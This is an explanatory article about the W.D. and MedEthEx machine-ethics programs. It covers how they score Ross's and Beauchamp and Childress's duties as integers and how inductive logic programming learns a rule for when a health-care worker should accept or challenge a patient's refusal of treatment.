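# Learning to balance conflicting duties from ethicists' judgments: the W.D. and MedEthEx programs

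## Conflicting duties and the search for a decision procedure

W.D. and MedEthEx are computer programs that give advice on moral dilemmas. Michael Anderson of the University of Hartford and Chris Armen of Amherst College, both computer scientists, built them between 2004 and 2006 with the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson of the University of Connecticut. A user describes how far each available action would satisfy or violate several moral duties, and the program identifies the ethically preferable action. The builders used machine learning to derive the rule for weighing the duties from example cases on which, they believed, ethicists agree about the right answer. MedEthEx applies such a rule to one medical question, whether a health-care worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

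The work belongs to machine ethics, which concerns how machines themselves behave, whereas computer ethics concerns how people use them. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, hoped to keep increasingly autonomous machines from doing harm and to make ethical theory more precise in the process. They also wanted to address the specific philosophical problem of how to decide what to do when several duties conflict.

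### Duties that can give way

*How Machines Can Advance Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2009) illustrates the problem with an everyday example. You have promised your elderly parents that you will clean out their gutters. As you are about to leave, a friend phones to ask for a ride because her car has broken down some distance away, and she reminds you that you owe her a favour. Your promise is a reason to go to your parents, and the favour you owe is a reason to go to your friend. A general duty to do good supports both choices, since either trip would help somebody.

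Each of these is a prima facie duty, an obligation that holds unless a stronger one overrides it. The term comes from W. D. Ross (1877–1971), a Scottish philosopher at Oxford whose initials gave the W.D. program its name. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) apologised for the phrase because "prima facie" suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false, whereas he meant an objective fact about one element of a situation. If you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose but can prevent a serious accident by not turning up, you should break the appointment, but you still have a prima facie duty to keep the promise. Ross thought you would feel some compunction and ought to make it up to your friend somehow. Likewise, if you drive off to help the stranded friend, you still owe your parents something for the gutters.

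Ross compared this with the forces on a moving body. Each force tends to move the body in its own direction, but the actual movement depends on all of them together. Similarly, an act can tend to be right because it keeps a promise and wrong because it leaves somebody stranded. Whether it is your actual duty depends on the act as a whole.

He suggested seven prima facie duties, without claiming that the list was complete or final:

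- fidelity: keep your promises, including implicit ones such as the undertaking not to lie that comes with entering a conversation;
- reparation: make amends for wrongs you have done;
- gratitude: return the services that others have done you;
- justice: prevent or upset a distribution of happiness that does not match people's merit;
- beneficence: make the condition of others better in virtue, intelligence or pleasure;
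- self-improvement: better your own condition in virtue or intelligence;
- non-maleficence: do not injure others.

Anderson and colleagues adopt all seven of Ross's duties but change what some of them mean. They widen justice to cover people's rights as well as their deserts, and they treat self-improvement as a special duty to oneself, which they consider the sound part of ethical egoism. Ross saw no special principle behind self-improvement. He thought we feel more responsible for our own character only because we have more control over it. Later in the same chapter he included justice and self-improvement in the duty to produce as much good as possible, which leaves the five basic duties listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010). These differences don't affect MedEthEx, which uses neither justice nor self-improvement.

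### Why Ross left conflicts to judgment

When several duties apply, Ross's instruction is to study the situation as fully as you can until you form the considered opinion that one of them is more pressing than the rest. He held that this can never be more than an opinion, because a statement expresses knowledge only if it is self-evident or follows validly from self-evident premises. He thought it self-evident to a mature mind, as an axiom of arithmetic is, that promises ought, other things being equal, to be kept. But it is not self-evident that you ought to fetch your friend this afternoon, since the act has features that count for it and features that count against it, and it will affect people in ways you cannot foresee. You cannot deduce it either, because the general principles establish only that the act is right in one respect and wrong in another, and Ross held that no further principle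 leads from there to an overall verdict. He compared this to judging a poem, where nobody calculates the beauty of the whole from a list of beauties and faults.

The duties have no fixed ranking in which, for example, fidelity always overrides beneficence, but they do have some order. Ross called non-maleficence more stringent than beneficence, and he thought keeping promises normally comes before doing good. Suppose keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else. Ross denied that the extra unit would justify breaking the promise; only a much greater disparity would.

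How much order this gives the duties is open to dispute. *An Unconnected Heap of Duties?*, which defends Ross against the charge that his theory is unsystematic and gives no guidance, separates two claims in his remarks. The weaker claim is that a promise has a weight of its own, which a benefit must exceed to justify breaking it. This is enough to explain the 1,000-unit case without a general ranking of duties. The stronger claim is that some duties are weightier by nature, so that no benefit could outweigh the most serious instances of them. The paper finds this claim unattractive for promises and more plausible for killing the innocent. On either reading, Ross holds that something general can be said about how duties compare, but he doubts that it will ever amount to a procedure.

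### Four tests for an ethical theory

The Andersons and Armen wanted a procedure. They chose an action-based theory, one that tells an agent what to do in a dilemma, because a programmer can give a machine principles of action more easily than other kinds of ethical instruction. Anderson and colleagues require four qualities of such a theory:

- consistency: it never makes one action both right and wrong in the same circumstances;
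- completeness: it tells us how to act in any dilemma we might face;
- practicality: we can actually follow it;
- agreement with intuition: what it requires and forbids matches the intuitions of expert ethicists.

They argue that Ross's theory can fail all four if it lacks a decision procedure. One duty may make an action right while another makes the same action wrong, which is inconsistent. The theory then doesn't identify a correct action, so it is incomplete and nobody can follow it. Each person settles the conflict by intuition, so people can do whatever they like and afterwards claim that the duty favouring it was the most important. The theory would then permit acts that ethicists consider wrong.

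Ross would have accepted the description but denied that it is a defect. He himself raised the objection that a theory of many conflicting duties gives us no principle for discerning our actual duty, and he replied that his opponents are in the same position. The ideal utilitarians held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, and they counted both knowledge and pleasure as goods. They must sometimes choose between some knowledge and some pleasure, and they too have only an opinion to go on. Ross added that we are not entitled to assume in advance that every right act is right for the same reason.

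The charge of inconsistency looks like the weakest of the four. For Ross, an act can be both prima facie right and prima facie wrong without contradiction, just as a body can have two forces acting on it, because neither description is a verdict on the act. Completeness is harder to settle. Ross held that an act is one's actual duty if it has the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. In that sense there is always an answer, or at least a tie. But he also said, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, that there are no general rules for estimating how stringent the competing obligations are, so the theory contains no method for finding the answer. As for practicality, Ross thought that we are more likely to do our duty if we reflect carefully than if we act on caprice, and that we must be content with that.

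Ross and the Andersons are close on the fourth test. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the chapter that sets out his theory, Ross (1930) called the moral convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "the data of ethics", and held that they should be given up only when they conflict with convictions that survive reflection better. The Andersons trust a narrower group, professional ethicists. They worry, fairly, that people rationalise, but a decision procedure does not prevent this, because a user who wants a certain answer can shade the estimates that go into it. Some later researchers would drop the fourth test altogether. Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, criticise the Andersons' system for depending on intuitions, which may conflict, and instead derive principles from the formal properties that an agent's reasons must have to be coherent.

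Other philosophers shared the Andersons' dissatisfaction. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, complained in 1971 that a theory with several principles and no account of how to weigh them is "but half a conception", because rational discussion stops where the principles conflict. Rawls's theory puts its principles in a strict order, with basic rights always ahead of the distribution of benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Ross could reply that a strict order brings back absolute rules, and that it seems wrong that a massive gain for the worst off could never justify a trivial breach of a right. The Andersons looked for a rule between a strict order and no method of weighing, one that can let one duty win in mild cases and another in severe ones. To find it, they borrowed Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, which adjusts principles and judgments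 about cases to fit each other.

A more modest argument for a decision procedure holds even if Ross's theory is not defective. Anderson and Anderson point out that appealing to intuition does not help a machine and is of limited help to people, who may have no intuition about a case or may have different ones. This is reason enough to build the programs, but it does not show that a procedure exists. Ross denied that any principle leads from the competing duties to a verdict, so a learned rule that gave the right verdicts, even within one narrow type of dilemma, would be some evidence against him.

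### Jeremy, the utilitarian program

The team's first program, Jeremy, avoided conflicts of duty by recognising only one duty. Its name comes from Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who helped found hedonistic act utilitarianism. On that theory, the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, counting everyone affected equally.

Jeremy asks the user to name each person whom an action affects, and to estimate how pleasant or unpleasant the result would be for that person and how likely it is. It converts the five possible answers about pleasure, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, into 2, 1, 0, -1 and -2. Very likely, somewhat likely and not very likely become 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. For each person the program multiplies the two numbers, and it adds up the products for each action:

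*net pleasure of an action = sum over persons of (pleasure × likelihood)*

It then recommends the action with the highest total, or several actions if they tie.

The gutters example can serve as a test, using invented estimates. Suppose that clean gutters would very likely be somewhat pleasurable for your parents, and a missed visit would very likely be somewhat displeasurable. Being picked up would very likely be very pleasurable for your friend. If you leave her by the road, a very displeasurable wait is only somewhat likely, because she may find another ride.

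| Action | Parents | Friend | Net pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the gutters | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | -2 × 0.5 = -1.0 | -0.2 |
| Fetch the friend | -1 × 0.8 = -0.8 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 0.8 |

Jeremy would recommend going to your friend. That may well be right, but its calculation includes neither the promise nor the favour owed. A utilitarian can reply that breaking the promise disappoints the parents and weakens trust, and that the calculation should include these effects. Ross had already objected that a slightly larger amount of good on the other side would still outweigh them, and the theory would then require you to break your word. He did not believe that anyone really thinks of promises in that way.

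Anderson and colleagues judged the theory behind Jeremy to be consistent, complete and capable of being made practical. A machine might even follow it better than a person does, because it calculates strictly, is impartial and can check every possible action. They rejected the theory on the fourth test because most ethicists believe it permits violating individual rights whenever doing so gives a higher total, such as by killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. On Jeremy's scale, if death is very displeasurable, rescue is very pleasurable and both are very likely, the killing scores -1.6 for the victim and 8 for the five.

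For Jeremy's successors, the team kept the idea of estimating intensity, duration and the number of people affected, and combined these estimates into a single whole number for how much an action satisfies or violates each duty.

### From Ross's duties to medical ones

Instead of Ross's list of duties, MedEthEx uses the shorter one in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979) by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence, beneficence and justice. The last three are also on Ross's list. Respect for autonomy, the duty not to interfere with a patient's effective control over his or her own care, reflects medicine's move away from paternalism.

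The papers appeared over about three years. In 2004 the Andersons and Armen presented "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop of AAAI's national conference on artificial intelligence in San Jose. It made the general case for the field and described prototype systems. A longer paper, "Towards Machine Ethics: Implementing Two Action-Based Ethical Theories", followed at AAAI's symposium on machine ethics in autumn 2005 (AAAI, 2005). The program Jeremy implemented Bentham's theory, and W.D. implemented Ross's.

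Two 2006 papers introduced the medical adviser. "MedEthEx: A Prototype Medical Ethics Advisor" appeared at a conference on innovative applications of artificial intelligence, and "An Approach to Computing Ethics" appeared in the July/August issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. The Andersons, without Armen, published "Machine Ethics: Creating an Ethical Intelligent Agent" in the winter 2007 issue of *AI Magazine*. They cite that article for EthEl, an elder-care system that uses the rule learned for MedEthEx to decide when to remind a patient to take medication and when a refusal is serious enough to report.

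## Scoring duties with integers in W.D. and MedEthEx

W.D. was the team's first program to consider more than one duty. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey of the field, dates it to 2004 and notes that users had to describe a dilemma themselves by putting values on how far each possible action satisfied or violated Ross's duties.

In 2006, Anderson and colleagues set out a scale with five values. An action gets +2 if it satisfies a duty as far as possible, +1 if it satisfies the duty minimally, 0 if it neither satisfies nor violates the duty, -1 if it violates the duty, and -2 if the violation is serious. This integer is the action's duty level.

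The choice between the gutters and the stranded friend might be scored on that scale as follows. The levels are invented, and another user could reasonably pick different ones.

| Duty | Clean the gutters | Fetch the friend |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | +1 | -1 |
| Reparation | 0 | 0 |
| Gratitude | -1 | +1 |
| Justice | 0 | 0 |
| Beneficence | +1 | +2 |
| Self-improvement | 0 | 0 |
| Non-maleficence | 0 | 0 |

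The promise and the favour owed now have their own rows, but a program with several duties also needs a rule for combining them, because the right action depends on how much each duty counts. If every duty counts equally, the gutters total 1 and the friend totals 2, so you should fetch your friend. If fidelity counts double, the gutters total 2 and the friend totals 1, so you should keep your promise.

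### What W.D. learned

By 2006 the team had rejected the obvious rule, a weighted sum. Under this rule, each duty has a fixed weight that expresses its importance, and the program multiplies each level by the weight, adds up the products, and chooses the action with the higher total. Anderson and colleagues write that linear weights cannot express how the duties relate to each other, and they cite their 2005 paper on Jeremy and W.D. for the point. They had therefore probably considered weights by 2005, but this doesn't show that the 2004 version of W.D. used them.

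They wanted something more flexible than fixed weights because they did not know whether the duties form a partial order, which is a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked, or whether some groups of duties behave differently from others. They also did not know whether the ranking is transitive, meaning that if fidelity outweighs gratitude and gratitude outweighs beneficence, fidelity must outweigh beneficence. Fixed weights settle the ranking questions in advance, because any two numbers can be compared and the comparison is always transitive. Inductive logic programming (ILP), which produces if-then rules from examples, leaves the questions open.

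It is less clear what W.D. itself ever learned. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) reports that the team implemented its system of Ross's duties with ILP, which suggests a finished learning program, but the team's own papers suggest something more modest. Their 2006 conference paper on MedEthEx describes learning relations among Ross's duties as an idea first postulated in 2005. In the same year, Anderson and colleagues wrote that they still wanted to try larger sets of duties, and the only learned rule they printed covers three medical duties. The Andersons' website, Machine Ethics, lists Jeremy and MedEthEx among its projects but not W.D.

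Most likely, W.D. gave the team a way to describe dilemmas in terms of seven duties, and they proposed using ILP to learn how to weigh the duties. There is no good evidence that they had a general rule for all seven by 2006, so MedEthEx is the program to judge the method by.

### The refusal dilemma

The team presented an early paper on MedEthEx in autumn 2005, at an AAAI symposium on AI in eldercare. Anderson and colleagues give five reasons for choosing medicine:

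- Beauchamp and Childress's theory has four duties, which is more manageable than seven;
- one member of the team had a background in biomedical ethics;
- health-care workers usually have the information needed to judge whether a dilemma involves a duty, and how strongly;
- biomedical ethicists agree with each other more than ethicists in other applied fields do;
- new treatments and an ageing population make ethical advice urgent.

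They also had a practical reason to build an adviser before a machine that acts by itself. An adviser can ask a person for the morally relevant facts, which an autonomous machine would have to find out on its own.

The dilemma arises when a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that a health-care professional has recommended. Trying again to change the patient's mind may challenge the patient's autonomy without good cause, but if the professional accepts the refusal as final, the patient may be harmed by a decision made in ignorance or fear. The dilemma involves nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy, but not justice.

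Much depends on whether the patient's decision is fully autonomous. Anderson and colleagues take three criteria for full autonomy from a biomedical ethics textbook. The patient must understand the medical situation and the likely consequences of going without treatment well enough. The decision must be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from other people or a lack of money. It must also be sufficiently free of internal constraints, which include pain, the effects of medication, irrational fears, and values the patient will probably not hold for long.

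### What each integer means

The five general levels are vague, since people may disagree about what counts as a serious violation. For the refusal dilemma, the team gave each integer a specific meaning:

| Level | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | This action will probably prevent severe harm to the patient | This action will probably improve the patient's quality of life significantly | The worker does as the patient wishes and believes the decision is fully autonomous |
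| +1 | This action will probably prevent some harm | This action will probably improve it somewhat | The worker does as the patient wishes but believes the decision is not fully autonomous |
| 0 | This action will probably neither cause nor prevent harm | Neither action will probably improve it | Not used |
| -1 | This action will probably cause some avoidable harm | The other action would probably have improved it somewhat | The worker tries again to change the patient's mind |
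| -2 | This action will probably cause severe avoidable harm | The other action would probably have improved it significantly | Not used |

Respect for autonomy uses only three of the five integers. It is never scored 0, which would mean that the duty has no bearing on the action, because autonomy is always at stake when a patient has refused treatment. It is never scored -2 either, because Anderson and Anderson explain a strong violation of autonomy as forcing patients to do what they don't want to do, and neither of the two available actions goes that far.

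Trying again always scores -1, however well or badly the patient has thought about the decision. Accepting a refusal scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it is confused, so accepting a confused refusal still counts as respecting the patient's autonomy, only less so. The team's scale therefore rules out the view that going along with a decision based on a false belief does nothing for autonomy, or even violates it.

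The nonmaleficence column is broader than Ross's nonmaleficence, which is the duty not to injure others. When a patient refuses treatment and dies of an infection, the infection causes the harm, but accepting the refusal still scores -2. An action also gets a positive level for preventing harm, which looks more like beneficence on Ross's list. Anderson and Anderson seem to have intended this, since they describe the duty in terms of allowing harm as well as causing it.

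The two actions also get equal and opposite scores on both welfare duties. If treatment would significantly improve the patient's life, trying again gets +2 for beneficence and accepting his refusal gets -2. The table's wording guarantees this pattern for beneficence, and the published cases follow it for nonmaleficence. MedEthEx therefore gives trying again full credit for everything the treatment would achieve. A patient who has refused three times may be very unlikely to agree on the fourth, but the levels do not separately account for the chance of persuading him.

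### From answers to levels

The expert who trains MedEthEx uses a training module to describe each action, rate each affected duty on a five-step scale from very violated to very satisfied, and finally enter the correct action. Doctors and nurses who want advice answer questions rather than choosing the integers for the duties themselves. The team built this question-and-answer interface from ethicists' knowledge of how the duties apply to this dilemma.

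The interface has a finite state automaton for each duty. Each automaton is a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them based on the input. In MedEthEx, the starting and intermediate states are questions. Each answer leads to another question or to a final state, which is either a duty level or a request for more information.

Anderson and colleagues describe a patient who refuses an antibiotic. The drug is almost certain to cure an infection that would otherwise probably kill him, but he has long-standing religious beliefs that forbid him to take medication. The following questions are an illustration, built from the team's definitions, of how the automata could reach the levels for this case:

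- *Respect for autonomy.* Does the patient understand his condition and what will probably happen without the drug? Suppose he does. Is anyone putting pressure on him, or is he short of money? No. Does his refusal come from pain, medication, an irrational fear or a value he will probably give up? No, because he has held these beliefs for a long time. The decision is fully autonomous, so accepting it gets +2 and trying again gets -1.
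- *Nonmaleficence.* Is he likely to suffer avoidable harm without the drug? Yes. Would the harm be severe? Yes, because he will probably die. Accepting gets -2 and trying again gets +2.
- *Beneficence.* Would the drug probably improve his quality of life? Yes. Would the improvement be significant? Yes. Accepting gets -2 and trying again gets +2.

If the doctor did not know whether the patient understood the prognosis, the questions on autonomy could end in a request for more information. She would then have to talk to the patient again before she could get advice.

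Once every duty has a level for both actions, MedEthEx applies its learned rule to determine whether one action supersedes the other, that is, is ethically preferable to it. In the antibiotic case, the answer is to accept the refusal. Anderson and colleagues hold that health-care workers must respect a competent adult's fully autonomous decision even if they disagree with it, because patients should control what happens to their own bodies.

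MedEthEx's interface gives users less discretion than W.D. did. W.D. users had to decide how strongly an action satisfied an abstract duty, while MedEthEx users mostly report on the patient. Two doctors who know the same patient are more likely to agree about whether he understands the prognosis than about how many points to give autonomy. Someone still has to decide when understanding is sufficient or harm is severe, and the program cannot check the answer.

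### The duty differential

MedEthEx does not need to know the level of each action separately. Its rule compares the actions by their duty differentials:

*duty differential = first action's level on a duty - second action's level on the same duty*

A positive differential means that the duty favours the first action, and a negative one means that it favours the second. With accepting as the first action and trying again as the second, the fatal antibiotic case comes out as follows:

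| Duty | Accept | Try again | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | -2 | +2 | -4 |
| Beneficence | -2 | +2 | -4 |
| Respect for autonomy | +2 | -1 | +3 |

The case is therefore the triple (-4, -4, 3). Swapping the two actions reverses every sign and gives (4, 4, -3).

Anderson and Anderson use a milder version of the example, in which the antibiotic would prevent complications that are unlikely to be severe. Accepting gets -1 for both nonmaleficence and beneficence, and trying again gets +1 for both. The patient's reasons are the same, so the levels for autonomy don't change. The triple is (-2, -2, 3), and the correct action is again to accept.

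Using differentials loses some information. Two actions with levels of +2 and +1 on a duty have a differential of 1, and so do two actions with levels of -1 and -2, so the program treats the two situations alike even though both actions satisfy the duty in the first and violate it in the second. Each action can have any of five levels, so the 25 possible pairs of levels reduce to nine differentials, from -4 to +4. The loss doesn't matter in the refusal dilemma, because no two of its cases produce the same triple. It could matter in other dilemmas if ethicists thought that avoiding a serious wrong was more important than doing a little extra good.

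### Why degrees matter and weights fail

A comparison with another of the team's cases shows why they could not simply record whether an action satisfies or violates a duty. A patient with incurable cancer refuses further chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he no longer has cancer. His decision is not fully autonomous, and refusing will cost him some harm and some benefit:

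| Duty | Accept | Try again | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | -1 | +1 | -2 |
| Beneficence | -1 | +1 | -2 |
| Respect for autonomy | +1 | -1 | +2 |

Here the team's answer is to try again, but in the antibiotic case, which has the same plus and minus signs, the answer is to accept. A program given only the signs would have to treat the two patients alike and would get one of them wrong. Anderson and Anderson later turned this into a general test. If two dilemmas have the same profile but ethicists recommend different actions, the description must be missing an ethically relevant feature or need finer levels.

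The same two cases bear out the team's claim about linear weights. Call the weights of nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy *n*, *b* and *a*. A weighted sum recommends accepting if the weighted differentials add up to more than zero, and trying again if they add up to less than zero. The correct answers therefore require:

- antibiotic: -4*n* - 4*b* + 3*a* > 0, so *n* + *b* must be less than 0.75*a*;
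- chemotherapy: -2*n* - 2*b* + 2*a* < 0, so *n* + *b* must be more than *a*.

No positive weight for autonomy meets both conditions. The losses from refusal are twice as large in the antibiotic case, so a weighted sum counts them twice as heavily. Autonomy's lead grows only from 2 to 3, which is too little to offset the larger losses. Autonomy would need a negative weight, which would make respecting the patient count against an action.

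This result depends on how far apart the levels are. If accepting a fully autonomous decision scored +4 instead of +2, the antibiotic case would require only that *n* + *b* be less than 1.25*a*, and weights could fit both cases. So the two examples rule out weights for the scale the team used, provided the program just adds up the weighted differentials, but not for every scale. A learned rule can instead set a separate minimum for each duty, so that a differential of 3 for autonomy has an effect that a differential of 2 does not.

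### Eighteen cases and 729 triples

The team counts 18 possible cases of the refusal dilemma. The number follows from what the user can report about the patient and the treatment:

| Duty | What the user reports | Accept | Try again | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonmaleficence | Treatment would prevent no harm | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Treatment would prevent some harm | -1 | +1 | -2 |
| | Treatment would prevent severe harm | -2 | +2 | -4 |
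| Beneficence | Treatment would not improve quality of life | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Treatment would improve it somewhat | -1 | +1 | -2 |
| | Treatment would improve it significantly | -2 | +2 | -4 |
| Respect for autonomy | The decision is fully autonomous | +2 | -1 | +3 |
| | The decision is not fully autonomous | +1 | -1 | +2 |

There are three possibilities for nonmaleficence, three for beneficence and two for autonomy, and any combination can occur:

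*3 × 3 × 2 = 18*

Two of the 18 cases are hardly dilemmas, because there is no reason to try again when treatment would neither prevent harm nor improve the patient's life. In the other 16, respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, but at least one of the welfare duties favours trying again.

MedEthEx can learn how nonmaleficence and beneficence each compare with autonomy, but it has no case in which these two welfare duties conflict with each other. The count assumes that a recommended treatment can only help, so it leaves out a drug that would improve a patient's life but carries a serious risk of harm. A doctor could still enter such a drug by estimating its overall effect, but she would then be balancing its harms against its benefits herself, before the program received the case.

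Anderson and colleagues place the 18 cases in a much larger space. If all three duties could take any level from -2 to +2, each differential could take nine values:

*9 × 9 × 9 = 729*

They picture each triple as a point in three dimensions, with one axis for each duty. The highest point, (4, 4, 4), represents a case in which all three duties favour the preferable action as strongly as possible. The refusal dilemma cannot produce this case, because a differential of 4 for autonomy would require forced treatment as the alternative. The 18 cases and their reversed versions occupy 36 of the 729 points, or about 5 percent. The scale allows the other 693 combinations, but this dilemma cannot produce them.

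The same arithmetic suggests why Ross's full list would have been much harder to work with. Seven duties with nine possible differentials each give

*9⁷ = 4,782,969*

combinations, or about 4.8 million. Reversing the actions reverses the answer, so a verdict on one combination also supplies the verdict on its mirror image. That still leaves about 2.4 million combinations for Ross's duties, compared with 364 for three duties, if one sets aside the combination in which every differential is zero.

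Many combinations require no weighing because one action does at least as well as the other on every duty. With three duties, this is true of 249 of the 729 combinations, or about 34 percent. With seven, it is true of 156,249, or about 3 percent. In the rest, duties conflict. Real dilemmas might produce only a small share of these conflicts, as the refusal dilemma does, and a good rule might settle large groups of them at once. But a general version of W.D. would have needed either ethicists' judgments on far more kinds of conflict than MedEthEx covers, or a strong reason to think that a few judgments apply to the others.

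## How the program learns which action is preferable

In *MedEthEx*, the conference paper on the program, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) use inductive logic programming, a machine learning method, to derive principles from judged cases of one type of dilemma. They then apply those principles to similar cases and to new ones that nobody has judged. The process involves only five training cases and three duties, so a reader can follow it by hand.

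### Rules from examples

*Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) introduces ILP with an example of four people. Alice and Bob build lego for a living, and Claire and Dave are estate agents. Only Alice and Claire enjoy lego, and only Alice is happy. If we want to learn a rule for who is happy, Alice is a positive example and the other three are negative examples. The facts about jobs and lego are background knowledge, which the learner may use in its rules.

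A rule covers an example if the example follows from the rule together with the background knowledge. A rule is complete if it covers every positive example, and consistent if it covers no negative example. The learner searches through possible rules for one that is both:

| Candidate rule | Whom it covers | Complete? | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego builders are happy | Alice, Bob | Yes | No |
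| Estate agents are happy | Claire, Dave | No | No |
| People who enjoy lego are happy | Alice, Claire | Yes | No |
| Lego builders who enjoy lego are happy | Alice | Yes | Yes |

The last rule is a single clause, whose conclusion is true if all of its conditions hold. When one clause can't cover every positive example, the learner can add another with "or", so an example needs to satisfy only one of them.

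"Complete" and "consistent" are weaker requirements in ILP than in the team's four tests for an ethical theory. A complete rule only has to get the positive training examples right, while a complete theory has to cover any dilemma. A rule can therefore be both complete and consistent in the ILP sense and still give bad advice on every case outside its training.

Training examples often contain errors, so most ILP systems look for a rule that covers as many positive and as few negative examples as possible. Anderson and colleagues instead require MedEthEx's rule to cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, so an ethicist's mistaken verdict would shape the rule as much as a sound one.

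ILP can also learn relations between two things, as MedEthEx requires. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, use a family as their example. The learner starts with the rule that a grandfather is the father of a parent, and the facts that Henry is Jane's father and Jane is the mother of John and Alice. It has no definition of a parent. The positive examples are that Henry is the grandfather of John and of Alice. One of the negative examples is that John is not the grandfather of Henry. The learner can account for these examples by adding the hypothesis that mothers are parents.

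The order of the names matters in this example, since "Henry is the grandfather of John" is true and the reverse is false. Order also matters in a drug design application that Cropper and Dumančić describe, where a positive example states that drug 20 is more active than drug 15. From many such pairs, an ILP system called Golem learned rules that predict which of two drugs is more active by comparing their chemical properties. MedEthEx similarly learns to predict which of two actions is preferable by comparing their duty levels.

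### Two examples from each verdict

MedEthEx learns the relation *supersedes(Action1, Action2)*, which is true when the first action is ethically preferable to the second. In one case, a patient refuses a life-saving antibiotic because of his long-standing religious beliefs. The team judges that accepting his refusal is preferable to trying again to persuade him, so *supersedes(accept, try again)* is a positive example. Swapping the actions gives *supersedes(try again, accept)*, which is false and becomes a negative example.

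Each of the ethicist's judgments therefore supplies two training examples, one positive and one negative. Without the negative examples, the learner could stop at the rule that every action supersedes every other, because this rule covers all the positive examples.

The swap is valid as long as one action is better, since two actions can't each be preferable to the other. But it has no obvious way to handle ties. The training module asks the expert for the correct action, so an ethicist who thinks accepting and trying again are equally defensible has no suitable answer to enter.

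These are the five cases in the conference paper's training run, in order. Each triple lists the differentials for nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. In the positive example, the correct action comes first.

| Case | Why the patient refuses | Correct action | Positive example | Negative example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Irrational fear; the infection is probably lethal | Try again | (4, 4, -2) | (-4, -4, 2) |
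| 2 | Long-standing religious belief; the infection is probably lethal | Accept | (-4, -4, 3) | (4, 4, -3) |
| 3 | False rumours about a drug that only relieves symptoms | Accept | (0, -2, 2) | (0, 2, -2) |
| 4 | Denial of having cancer; chemotherapy would add a few months | Try again | (2, 2, -2) | (-2, -2, 2) |
| 5 | Resignation to a disfiguring growth that surgery could remove | Try again | (0, 4, -2) | (0, -4, 2) |

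### Why the team chose ILP

The team chose ILP partly because the relationships between the duties were unclear, and they thought linear weights were not expressive enough to capture them. They also give two technical reasons. ILP produces Horn clauses, rules with one conclusion and a list of conditions that must all hold, and a program can automatically check whether a principle in this form is consistent across all cases. ILP also makes it easier to state commonsense knowledge about the duties, use it in learning and update it later.

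Two general strengths of ILP also suit the problem. According to Cropper and Dumančić, it can learn from a small number of examples, often only one, and people can read the rules it produces. The first strength matters because dilemmas with an agreed answer are scarce, and the second because a doctor has good reason to want to inspect a rule before she follows it.

However, MedEthEx uses little of ILP's expressive power. The program turns each case into three differentials, so each case fits in one row of a three-column table. A simpler method could learn from such a table, such as a decision tree, which classifies cases by applying a series of tests to the columns. ILP has a clearer advantage when the rules must describe relations that don't fit in a table, such as those in a family tree.

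### The "favors" condition

The clauses in the conference paper consist of conditions called *favors*. Each condition compares the two actions on one duty, and *R* is a whole number that sets how large the difference must or may be. There are two forms:

- *favors(1, duty, R)* is true if the first action's level on the duty exceeds the second's by at least *R*;
- *favors(2, duty, R)* is true if the second action's level exceeds the first's by some amount from 0 to *R*.

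The first form requires the first action to do better on this duty by at least *R*. The second form allows the first action to do worse on this duty, but by no more than *R*. Despite its name, the second form also holds when the actions are equal on this duty.

Changing *R* has opposite effects on the two forms. The table lists the duty differentials that satisfy each condition:

| *R* | *favors(1, duty, R)* | *favors(2, duty, R)* |
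|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, -1 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 0, -1, -2 |
| 3 | 3, 4 | 0, -1, -2, -3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0, -1, -2, -3, -4 |

The learner can make a clause more specific, so that it covers fewer cases, by changing *R* or adding another condition. Raising *R* in the first form requires the first action to beat the second by a larger margin, and lowering *R* in the second form reduces how far the first action may fall short. To cover more cases, the learner can add another clause.

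MedEthEx looks for the least specific specialization, the smallest narrowing of the rule that excludes the negative examples. Cropper and Dumančić call this kind of search top-down. The learner starts with a rule that is too general and narrows it. A bottom-up learner starts with a rule that fits little more than the examples and widens it. The choice matters when there are few examples, because a top-down learner gives a verdict on many cases unlike any in its training.

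### Case 1: an irrational fear

The program starts with the most general rule possible, that every action supersedes every other. In case 1, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and he refuses an antibiotic because of an irrational fear. His decision is not fully autonomous, so the doctor should try again to change his mind.

The starting rule covers the positive example (4, 4, -2), but it also covers the negative example (-4, -4, 2), so it is complete and inconsistent. The learner adds one condition:

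*supersedes if favors(1, nonmaleficence, 1)*

One action now supersedes another if it is better on nonmaleficence by at least 1. Trying again is better than accepting by 4, so the rule covers the positive example but no longer covers the negative one, in which accepting would supersede trying again.

A threshold of 2, 3 or 4 would also have separated the two examples. The learner uses 1 because it excludes the fewest other cases. In effect, the program has generalized from one patient with a lethal infection to any treatment that would prevent harm, however slight. Anderson and colleagues accept that this kind of learning is somewhat speculative. If a region of possible cases contains no known negative example, the program treats every case there as positive until somebody finds a counterexample.

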